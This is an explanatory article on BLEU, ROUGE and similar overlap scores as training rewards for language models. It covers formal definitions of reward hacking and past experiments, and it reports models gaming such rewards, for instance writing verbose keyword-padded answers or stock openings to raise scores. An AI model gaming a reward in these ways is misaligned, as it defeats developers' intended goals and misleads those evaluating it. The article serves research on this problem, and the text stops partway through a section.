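# BLEU and other text-overlap rewards: can they be gamed, and do they keep language models factual?

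## What is an overlap reward, and what counts as hacking it?

BLEU is a formula that scores a text by counting the words and phrases it shares with another text of known quality. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed it in *BLEU* (2002) as a cheap substitute for human grading of machine translations. Developers can also use it as the reward when training a language model.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but follows instructions unreliably, so developers have it write answers to prompts, give each answer a score, called a reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Building one takes a large collection of judgements and a capable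 network to start from. An overlap reward avoids this training by storing a good answer to each prompt and counting how much of it appears in the model's attempt. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which revisited this approach for modern language models, found BLEU up to 48 times faster to compute than the scores of a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Someone still has to write the stored answers or pay for a stronger model to produce them.

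The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. A *reference* is a stored answer to a prompt, written by a person or a stronger model. A program scores the policy's answer by comparing it with the reference. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, so "on the mat" is a 3-gram that contains two 2-grams.

### BLEU by hand

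BLEU starts from precision, the share of n-grams in the answer that also occur in the reference. An answer can get high plain precision by repeating one matching word. Papineni and colleagues illustrated this with a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times, against the reference "The cat is on the mat". Every word matches, so precision is 7/7. They fixed this with clipping, which counts an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. That reference has "the" twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

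A program computes the clipped precision pₙ separately for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, then takes the geometric mean of the four values. Precision alone would still favour very short answers, since the two words "of the" match almost any long English reference perfectly. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length c of the answer and the length r of the reference:

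BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Overlong answers get no penalty of their own, because surplus words that match nothing already lower the precision.

If the answer is "the cat is on the mat" and the reference is "a cat is on the mat", the answer has "the" twice but the reference has it only once, so clipping counts just one "the" as a match.

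| n | n-grams in the answer | Matches after clipping | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |

The product of the four precisions is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76. Both sentences have six words, so the brevity penalty is exp(0) = 1 and BLEU is 0.76. (*Sacre BLEU Score*, a documentation page for the Python library TorchMetrics, lists 0.7598 for this answer with one further reference, which adds no matches.) Dropping the first word leaves "cat is on the mat", and every n-gram in this fragment matches the reference. All four precisions are then 1 and the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 6/5) = 0.82, so the ungrammatical fragment scores 0.82, higher than the correct sentence.

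With several references, BLEU caps each n-gram's count at its highest count in any single reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the answer. More references mean more chances to match. Papineni and colleagues scored one human translator at 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, so a BLEU score means little unless you know how many references were used.

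Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, a short text can score zero even when much of it matches the reference. When "the cat sat on the mat" is scored against the same reference, four of the six words match, and so do two pairs and one triple, but no run of four. One factor is zero, so the whole score is zero. Smoothing methods put a small value in place of the missing match, and Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven of them in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. The choice of method changes the score. Replacing the zero with a tenth of a match gives this sentence 0.22, and half a match gives 0.32. Exponential decay, which *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes as the default in the standard sacreBLEU software, is equivalent to half a match here. Adding one to the matches and totals for pairs and longer runs gives 0.43. In Chen and Cherry's tests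 on translations into English, smoothing raised the weak rank correlation between sentence scores and human judgements from 0.165 to between 0.224 and 0.236.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test corpus and warned that its scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgement. In their example, a system writes "East Asian economy" but all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia", so a good phrase loses its longer matches. These accidents cancel out when systems are compared over hundreds of sentences, with references from several translators. They remain in a training reward because it scores one answer at a time, often against one reference.

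Two metrics related to BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, recur in the experiments. ROUGE-L, which comes from summarisation research, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the cat sentences, that sequence is "cat is on the mat", which is five of the six words. Instead of looking for exact matches, BERTScore compares contextual embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each word in its surroundings. It can therefore give credit for matching "doctor" with "physician", which BLEU would count as a miss.

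### How a score changes the model

A preference reward model reaches its score by a different route. The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. The network assigns each answer a single number, s, and the Bradley–Terry model turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices that people made. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a typical network, with 3 billion parameters, that its developers had trained on about 80,000 examples. Once trained, the model needs only a prompt and an answer as input, not a reference.

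Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. That would be awkward if the training algorithm cared about absolute values, and the algorithm in most of the recent experiments does not. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, a reward function scores them, and each answer i receives an *advantage*:

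advantage of answer i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.30. The mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is about 0.075, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the last answer and lowers it for every token in the first two. A clipping rule, unrelated to the clipping in BLEU, limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

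This normalisation lets BLEU replace a reward model without any rescaling, because multiplying all four rewards by a hundred or adding five to each leaves the advantages unchanged. But if all four answers score zero, as they may under unsmoothed BLEU, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Smoothing can therefore affect what the policy learns. Normalisation also magnifies small differences. If the scores are 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.104, the best answer still gets an advantage of about 1.5, so a difference that could easily be an accident of wording pushes the policy about as hard as a large one.

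The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute the divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and average this over answers the policy writes. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to text that the starting model would rarely produce. Papers on GRPO call the frozen starting model the "reference model", which is unrelated to reference answers. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question.

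*AgentMath* (2025) drops the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Both train models for mathematics, and in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* a rule-based checker supplies the reward. Drifting far from the starting model is arguably less dangerous there than with a reward that only approximates good writing. So readers can't assume from "trained with GRPO" alone that anything held the policy near its starting point.

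### With or without a reference, counted or learned

It is tempting to describe the choice between BLEU and a reward model as simple scoring against sophisticated scoring. In fact they differ in two respects at once. BLEU has access to a reference and the reward model does not; BLEU follows a fixed counting rule and the reward model is a trained network. Existing classifications tend to run these together. Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, for instance, sorted the rewards in their software library into n-gram overlap metrics, model-based semantic metrics, human-preference metrics and a few other groups, a list that mixes how a score is made with what it looks at. Separating the two gives a grid:

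| | Compares the answer with a reference | Needs no reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed counting rule** | BLEU, ROUGE-L | answer length, share of distinct n-grams |
| **Trained network** | BERTScore, PrefBERT | preference reward model |

Li and colleagues built PrefBERT, a small network of 150 million parameters that takes in the reference and the answer together and outputs a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 examples with quality ratings from 1 to 5. BERTScore belongs in the same cell, although its network learned to represent words from ordinary text and the score involves no training on which answers people rate highly.

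The grid matters for interpreting the experiments. Suppose a policy trained on BLEU makes fewer false claims than one trained on a reward model. The cause might be that BLEU counts matching word sequences, or that it compares the policy's output with a good reference answer. Comparing only those two policies cannot separate the explanations. Adding a third policy, trained on a learned scorer that reads references, can help because that scorer shares the reference with BLEU and the learned judgement with the reward model.

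### A working definition of reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a testable definition of "reward hacking", a term people use loosely for almost any training result they dislike. First, the proxy (the measurable score) must correlate positively with the true reward (the quality its designers want) over the behaviour of a starting policy. Second, optimising for the proxy must produce a policy that earns a lower true reward than the starting policy did. Training on BLEU would meet this definition if BLEU tended to be higher for the better answers the model wrote before training, and training then raised BLEU but made the answers worse.

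Their traffic simulation shows both conditions. A few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers, the true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But a policy that maximises average speed learns to park cars across the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, and commutes become much longer than with ordinary drivers.

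The correlation requirement excludes scores that were never plausible measures of quality. For example, maximising the exact negative of true quality would produce terrible answers, but nobody would call that score a proxy. Because of the threshold, a policy that improves only a little, or less than a rival, does not count as hacking. The definition also distinguishes between a score that can be hacked and a training run that hacks it. A score is *hackable* if some policy that maximises it is worse than the starting point, and in principle almost any proxy is. Whether a particular training run produced such a policy is an empirical question.

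Laidlaw and colleagues also show why staying near the starting model helps. Write ρ for the correlation between proxy and true quality on the starting policy's answers, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

gain in true quality ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one, as KL divergence does, but with a much steeper charge for answers that the starting policy would almost never give. If ρ is 0.5 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees that quality has not fallen only while χ² stays below about 1.3. With ρ at 0.9 the limit is about 5.3. A weaker proxy leaves less room to move. Beyond the limit the formula promises nothing, though quality may still be fine.

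They also tested this on language models, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one to represent true quality. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without any penalty lowered the score to 9.16, a clear case of hacking, while the best KL penalty setting gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty setting gave 16.94. The proxy here was a learned reward model, so the risk is not limited to rewards that count words. They did not train a policy directly on the larger model because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. Nobody can measure the true quality of an answer directly, so every experiment on BLEU has to use a substitute, such as human raters or an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers).

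Memorisation, stylistic drift and a weak reward signal can also look like hacking in a trained model. When a policy memorises, it reproduces stored references word for word, so its BLEU rises on the training prompts without a matching rise on held-out ones. A hacked reward, by contrast, can keep rising on new prompts while the answers get worse. Chang and colleagues noticed stylistic drift in their BLEU-trained Qwen models, which had started opening answers with "Certainly!" A tic like that counts as hacking only if it is part of a change that raises the score and leaves readers worse off. As a control, they also trained two models on random numbers in place of a reward. The smaller one got worse on benchmarks, but this wasn't hacking, because random numbers correlate with nothing.

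A weakness of this definition is that its threshold is the model's quality at the start of training. That threshold is low for a raw pretrained model that barely follows instructions. A policy could improve sharply, then lose half of that improvement as its BLEU kept rising, and still count as unhacked because it finished above its starting point. Many people would want to know about the decline, and detecting it requires measurements taken during training, because comparing only the first and last models would miss it.

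### Factual and faithful

Whether an answer is true is a narrower question than whether it is good, and researchers use two easily confused terms for it. An answer has *factuality* if its claims are true of the world, and *faithfulness* if a given source document supports them. If a newspaper article says a bridge opened in 1932 when it actually opened in 1936, a summary that repeats 1932 is faithful but false, while one that corrects the date without comment is factual but unfaithful. Researchers don't always use the terms consistently. For example, Sifa and colleagues list a tool called SummaC under the "factuality" of summaries, although it checks whether a summary agrees with the article.

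An overlap reward compares the answer with a reference, which may itself contain errors. A program that counts n-grams gives a shared date the same credit as a shared turn of phrase of equal length.

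## What text would score highest on BLEU?

Copying the reference gives the highest possible BLEU score, 1. With a single reference, almost no other text scores 1. Every word must match, clipping rules out extra repeats, and the brevity penalty rules out shorter texts, so the text must contain exactly the reference's words, each the same number of times. Its runs of two, three and four words must also match, which fixes the order almost completely. If the same three-word phrase occurs three times, for example, a writer can swap the two passages between the repeats, but few texts allow this.

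A policy that games BLEU against a known reference therefore ends up copying it, which produces a good answer if the reference is good. But a policy that has only memorised references has nothing to copy on new prompts. GRPO makes memorising slow, because the policy never sees the reference and gets only one number per attempt. Chang and colleagues also made only one pass through their 5,000 training prompts. SFT makes memorising much easier, because it trains a model to reproduce each reference token by token. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an SFT model with one they had trained by reinforcement learning on keywords from the references. The SFT model had the higher BLEU on 1,000 training prompts, but not on 1,000 new prompts. Between the training prompts and the new ones, its answers' similarity in meaning to the references fell from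 0.85 to 0.76, while the other model's fell from 0.84 to 0.78.

A system can also be given the reference and still be unable to produce it. Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2014), in *BLEU Is Not the Colour*, had an older kind of translation system revise its translation of a document step by step, keeping each change only if it raised the BLEU score against the reference. They hoped to get high-quality translations for tuning the system, but the higher BLEU scores didn't bring the expected gain in quality.

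### When the reference is hidden

On a new prompt the policy has to write without knowing which reference the program will use. Its best strategy is to maximise the expected overlap, which means weighting the overlap with each possible reference by that reference's probability:

best answer = the y that maximises Σ P(reference | prompt) × overlap(y, reference)

Statisticians call this the minimum Bayes risk solution. "Risk" means expected loss, and the loss here is how far the answer falls short of full overlap.

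Suppose a prompt has three equally likely references, "a b x", "a y c" and "z b c", and the reward is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the one reference used for scoring. The answer "a b x" scores 1 against itself and 1/3 against each of the others, an average of 5/9, and the other two references have the same average. A model that maximises the average reward would instead write "a b c", which no reference author would write but which scores 2/3 every time because it shares two words with each reference.

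This happens because the expected score of an answer without repeated words is the average probability that its words appear in the reference. The words a, b and c each appear in two references out of three, while x, y and z each appear in one. The highest-scoring answer therefore uses the most probable words and leaves out those particular to one author. A model that imitated the authors perfectly would write each reference a third of the time and score 5/9 on average, while a model that wrote "a b c" every time would score 2/3. An overlap reward therefore favours giving up the authors' variety.

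BLEU also counts longer runs of words, which have the opposite effect. The table gives the average score for the blend and for a real reference as the formula includes longer runs, using the geometric mean without smoothing.

| Runs counted | "a b c" | Any one reference |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Words and pairs | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Words, pairs and triples | 0 | 0.33 |

Once triples count, the blend scores zero because no reference contains the run "a b c", so the policy does better to commit to one plausible reference. With exponential-decay smoothing, the gap is smaller, with the blend scoring 0.48 and the single reference 0.52. Full BLEU only counts runs of up to four words, so an answer of several hundred words can still blend references over longer stretches. Each run of four words can be something a reference author might well write, while the whole answer is a patchwork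 of the most common phrases.

Summarisation has a similar gap between the best possible score and human writing. In *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, Schluter (2017) concluded that even human writers cannot produce summaries that are optimal under ROUGE. She also proved that finding the summary with the highest ROUGE score is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is both fast and guaranteed to find it. This difficulty offers little protection against gaming, because simple greedy methods seemed to reach the optimum on three standard datasets.

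### What consensus texts look like

Machine translation researchers have built consensus texts of this kind for years without reinforcement learning. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence from a model, compared each sample with all the others, and kept the one with the highest average similarity. The samples served both as candidate translations and as stand-ins for the unknown reference. This method can only choose among the sampled texts, so it would never produce "a b c" from the three texts above. A policy in training is less restricted, because its probabilities change as it learns.

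The choice of similarity measure affected the length of the result. Müller and Sennrich compared several, including a smoothed form of BLEU and chrF-2, a score that counts runs of characters and gives more weight to covering the whole reference. These are the average lengths in tokens:

| Translation | Danish to Esperanto | Azerbaijani to English | Belarusian to Russian | German to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
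| Human reference | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| One random sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Best average BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 | 8.18 | 19.55 |
| Best average chrF-2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |

Translations chosen by BLEU were 3% to 7% shorter than the references, while those chosen by chrF-2 were too long in three of the four language pairs. The BLEU formula suggests one reason for the short translations. Suppose a 20-word answer matches a 20-word reference except for its last word. Deleting that word raises the geometric mean of the precisions by 5.7%, but the brevity penalty then lowers the score by 5.1%, for a net gain of 0.3%. BLEU therefore gives almost the same score whether a writer attempts a word that is very hard to predict or omits it, with a slight advantage for omitting it.

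Müller and Sennrich also found that the consensus translations overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search, the standard method, which looks for the single most probable translation. They explain, as the toy example would suggest, that a rare word seldom appears in the other samples, so a translation that contains it matches fewer of them. Plain sampling got the word frequencies right but gave the worst translations overall.

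Choosing the output most similar to the others also helps the consensus method avoid strange outputs, because these resemble nothing else in the pool. In tests with chrF-1, a variant that weights precision and coverage equally, the method produced fewer hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) than beam search or sampling. It was also less affected by corrupted training data. When about 10% of the training examples were untranslated copies of the source sentence, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of the consensus outputs.

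These results come from translation, and two good translations of a sentence differ far less than two good answers to "suggest a name for my café". The more the possible references differ, the less any single text can overlap with all of them, and the more generic the best compromise becomes. If one strong model writes all the references, they will probably be more alike, and the best compromise should then look like that model's typical answer. That would be much better than what a small pretrained model writes, so a policy starting from a small model could get much closer to the maximum BLEU score without becoming worse than it was at the start.

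### Cheap tricks and what stops them

The obvious ways to raise BLEU without writing a better answer each run into some part of the formula.

| Trick | Obstacle | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word that is sure to match | Clipping | "the" seven times gets a single-word precision of 2/7, and no pair matches |
| Write only a few safe words | Brevity penalty | Multiplies the score by 0.37 at half the reference's length and by 0.05 at a quarter |
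| Cover everything, then add padding | Precision | A perfect 100-word answer followed by 100 unmatched words falls from 1 to 0.50 |
| Use the right words in a random order | Runs of two to four words | Few of the longer runs match, so the geometric mean drops towards zero |

Stock phrases can raise BLEU despite all of these safeguards. Suppose a 100-word answer has 97 runs of four words, and only two of them match the reference. If many references open with the same six words, a policy can replace its own first six words with that opening. When the guess is right, the answer gains three more matching runs of four. The four-word precision rises from 2/97 to 5/97, which by itself raises BLEU by about a quarter, and the shorter runs add more. Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, an extra long match raises the score most when such matches are scarce, and phrases that many references share are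 the easiest source of them. This may explain the "Certainly!" openings of the BLEU-trained Qwen models, if enough of their references began that way.

BLEU also measures almost nothing about structure above the level of a phrase. If a 100-word reference is cut into ten blocks of ten words and the blocks are shuffled, every word matches, along with 90 of the 99 pairs, 80 of the 98 triples and 70 of the 97 runs of four. The result scores 0.86, although it may be unreadable. A policy gains nothing by shuffling, so this isn't an exploit like using stock phrases. But the reward does little to directly teach a policy to arrange an argument or avoid contradicting its first paragraph in its last, so the policy has to keep those abilities from its earlier training.

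### Scores that leave padding open

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the answer, the reverse of precision. If the score is recall alone, an extra sentence can never lower it and may raise it by matching more of the reference, so the best policy is to keep writing.

Jiang and colleagues tested a reward with this weakness. In their method, which they call RLVRR, a language model first picks out the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each, about 15% of the text in total. During training a program lists the keywords that occur in the policy's answer, in order and with repeats. For each key point, the content reward is then

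longest common subsequence of the two keyword lists / length of the longer list

If the reference has the keywords "evaporation, condensation, rain" once each in that order, an answer with the same keywords in the same order scores 1. An answer that repeats the list three times scores 1/3, because only three of its nine keywords line up with the reference. An answer with the keywords in reverse order also scores 1/3. A separate style reward, worth half of the total, uses small programs to check properties such as the answer's length and formatting.

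Jiang and colleagues then replaced the content formula with the plain share of keywords that appear anywhere in the answer. All three answers in the example would now score 1. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, with each version. Its average score on five instruction-following benchmarks was 31.1 with the original formula and 17.8 with the plain share. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its win rate fell from 35.3% to 8.5%. They report that with the plain share, the model wrote "excessively verbose outputs" to cover more keywords, which they call reward hacking.

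It doesn't qualify under the stricter definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, because the model started at 9.6 and ended well above that. But the style reward was still on and could account for the improvement, since the model reached 18.1 with no content reward at all. Counting keywords without regard to order or repetition therefore added nothing measurable to the style reward. The new formula dropped the checks on order and repetition together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. BLEU has both kinds of protection. It checks order by matching runs of words, where RLVRR uses an ordered list, and it limits repetition through precision, where RLVRR uses the longer list's length. BLEU's precision also covers every word of the answer, whereas the RLVRR content formula counts only keywords and leaves other padding to the style checks.

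In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed how well trivial answers can score on text overlap. They used ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", for which the standard measure of answer quality was ROUGE-L against forum users' answers. They tested two kinds of non-answer. One repeated the question five times, and the other was an answer to a different question, picked at random from the training data. On the validation questions, they compared these with RAG, a system that looks up documents before answering, their own system, which led the public leaderboard, and the longest of the human answers.

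| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 |
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |

Repeating the question scores well because the question contains names and terms that a real answer would also use. ROUGE-L requires matching words to come in the same order, and five copies give each word five chances to appear at the right point. The random answer matches little more than the style of the forum. For one question about protecting electronics from solar flares, an unrelated answer about "fast lanes" scored 19.4, while a human answer to the question scored 18.6.

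When Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers their system's answers beside the longest human ones, the volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and the rest were ties. ROUGE-L scored the system's answers higher. The human answers scored low partly because forum users can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them. Length also helped the system. The first tenth of each of its answers, about 18 tokens, scored 17.4, and the full answers, averaging 187 tokens, scored 24.4. Repeating that first tenth ten times raised the score only to 18.2, so most of the gain came from new words.

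Nobody in this study trained a model to maximise ROUGE-L, so the results show only that bad answers with good scores exist and are easy to find by hand. Repeating the question would work less well on BLEU, because clipping limits the credit for later copies and each copy lowers precision. A random answer of normal length avoids both problems and loses points only on longer runs of words.

### A theorem about imperfect rewards

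Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, in a certain strict sense, no better formula can close the remaining gaps. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies such that the proxy gives the first a higher expected score and the true reward gives the second a higher one. BLEU is hackable in this sense because, with the previous section's cat sentences, a policy that always writes the ungrammatical fragment gets a higher BLEU score than one that always writes the correct sentence.

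A proxy can rank all individual answers correctly and still be unsafe, because a policy is a probability distribution and its score is an average. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | True quality | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Middling | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.10 |

BLEU ranks the good, middling and bad answers in the right order, but the spacing between their scores also affects which policy has the higher average. A policy that always gives the middling answer has an average quality of 0.9 and an average BLEU of 0.12. A policy that gives the good answer half the time and the bad answer the other half has a lower average quality, 0.5, but a higher average BLEU, 0.20.

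The theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies considered must contain an *open set*, which is roughly a policy together with every slight variation of its probabilities. Under these conditions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies in the set identically. A proxy that is simpler than the true reward, and so ranks some policies differently, is therefore always hackable. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions never rank a pair of points in opposite orders within a region with volume, they must have the same contour lines.

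Whether the result holds depends mainly on which policies are considered. Skalse and colleagues show that it still holds when the policies are limited to those that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. It fails for a finite list of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, there is a proxy that is unhackable on that list, isn't constant, and still differs from the true reward.

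Text generation fits the setting if the answers have a maximum length. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and BLEU is the reward at the end. Real models may not meet one of the theorem's conditions, however. The theorem applies to the set of all possible policies, but a network with a few billion parameters can represent only a thin slice of them, which contains no open set. This hardly matters for BLEU, since simple counterexamples like the cat sentences exist anyway. The theorem matters more for any replacement for BLEU. Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward models learned from human preferences are "almost certainly hackable" too.

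The definition doesn't predict what a given training run will do, because it counts every pair of policies on which the two rewards disagree, including pairs that training would never reach. In the three-answer example, GRPO wouldn't move a policy from the middling answer to the mixture of good and bad. The bad answer has the lowest BLEU, so it never scores above the mean of its group, and training never reinforces it. The policy that maximises BLEU always gives the good answer. Laidlaw and colleagues compare only the proxy's best policy with the starting policy, and by that standard BLEU isn't hackable in this example. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes their standard as less strict.

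Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call for experiments to find out when hacking happens. They cite one such study, in which Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and trained on each. Hacking occurred in five of the nine.

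## What happened when earlier systems were trained on BLEU and ROUGE?

By 2015 researchers were training neural networks on BLEU and ROUGE for translation, summarisation and image captioning. The scores usually rose, but only some of the experiments included human ratings, so it is harder to tell whether the text improved.

### Training on the test metric

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook tried to fix two mismatches between how text generators were trained and how they were used in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). During training, a network predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference text, but in use it predicts from the words it has already generated, so one early mistake can lead to more. Developers also trained networks word by word but judged them on whole sentences, with BLEU or ROUGE.

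Their remedy used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. Like GRPO, it makes the words of a high-scoring answer more probable and those of a low-scoring one less probable, but here it used one sampled sentence at a time. This never worked from an untrained network, because a random string drawn from about 10,000 words shares almost nothing with the reference, which leaves no good answers to reinforce. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with a network already trained on the references. At first they used REINFORCE only for the last two or three words of each sentence and next-word training for the rest. They then extended REINFORCE back a few words at a time until it covered the whole sentence. They called the method MIXER.

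The table gives scores out of 100. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the answer.

| Task | Reward and test metric | Next-word training | MIXER | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news articles | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 | 22,259 |
| German-to-English subtitles | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 | 6,750 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 | 5,000 |

The test metric was also the reward, so these gains show only that the optimisation worked. For headline generation, though, Ranzato and colleagues trained with BLEU and ROUGE separately as the reward and scored the results on both metrics.

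| Headline writer trained on | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |
| ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |

Training on BLEU raised both BLEU and ROUGE-2, while training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 even more but left BLEU well below its starting value. Padding is a likely reason, since the version of ROUGE-2 used here measures only recall. The reference headlines average about ten words, and the network could write up to fifteen. A fifteen-word headline that contains a whole ten-word reference plus five extra words gets a perfect ROUGE-2 score but a BLEU score of only 63.

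One of MIXER's sample headlines is more fluent than the one from the network trained only on next-word prediction, but less faithful to the article. The article opened with a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy "if it does not take radical extra measures". MIXER left out the "if" and wrote that Greece "does not take radical measures". The other network's headline was close to gibberish.

BLEU doesn't check that a text ends where a sentence can end, and on short texts such as captions it can favour stopping in the middle of a phrase. Suppose the reference is "a dog runs on a beach" and the network is unsure about the last word. If it guesses "field", one word sequence of each length BLEU counts fails to match, and the score is 0.76. If it stops at "a dog runs on a", everything matches and only the brevity penalty applies, so the score is 0.82. A correct guess scores 1. Guessing therefore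 raises the expected score only if the network is at least 25% sure of the word. Dropping a wrong last word raises the score by 8% here, compared with only 0.3% in the 20-word example from the previous section.

The reference was also hidden from the captioning network, because each image had five captions by different people and training used one at random.

### Google asks human raters

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, worked on a far larger scale. Their network had eight layers to process the source sentence and eight to generate the translation. They trained it on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, then refined it with reinforcement learning.

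They avoided BLEU as the reward because of its problems on single sentences. Their substitute, GLEU, counts matching runs of one to four words, pooled across all lengths. The score is the smaller of precision (matches divided by the number of runs in the answer) and recall (matches divided by the number of runs in the reference). A missing four-word match no longer makes the score zero. Against the reference "a cat is on the mat", the sentence "the cat sat on the mat" scores zero under unsmoothed BLEU but 7/18, or 0.39, under GLEU. The fragment "cat is on the mat" scores higher than "the cat is on the mat" under BLEU, but both score 14/18 under GLEU.

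For each source sentence, they sampled 15 translations and subtracted the average reward from each translation's reward, much as GRPO does now. They also kept a small amount of next-word training for stability. Averaged over eight networks, BLEU on English–French rose from 38.95 to 39.92. On English–German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had gained about 0.4 on the development set.

The human test used an English–French system that combined eight networks. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

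| Translation | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

From the older system to the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human score by 0.59. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from reinforcement learning should have raised the human score by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues suggest that 500 sentences may have been too few, that the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

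BLEU rose, but the raters saw no benefit. A fall of 0.02 is too small to count as evidence of harm, so this isn't a demonstrated case of reward hacking.

Some of the gain may have come from learning to cover the whole source sentence. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues could raise BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 31.4 by adjusting two settings in the search for the final translation, one for length and one for coverage of the source. After reinforcement learning, the same adjustments raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2. They attribute the smaller increase to the network having already learned not to skip or add material.

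### Did the reward do anything?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suggested in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the gains in BLEU from reinforcement learning might have little to do with using BLEU as the reward.

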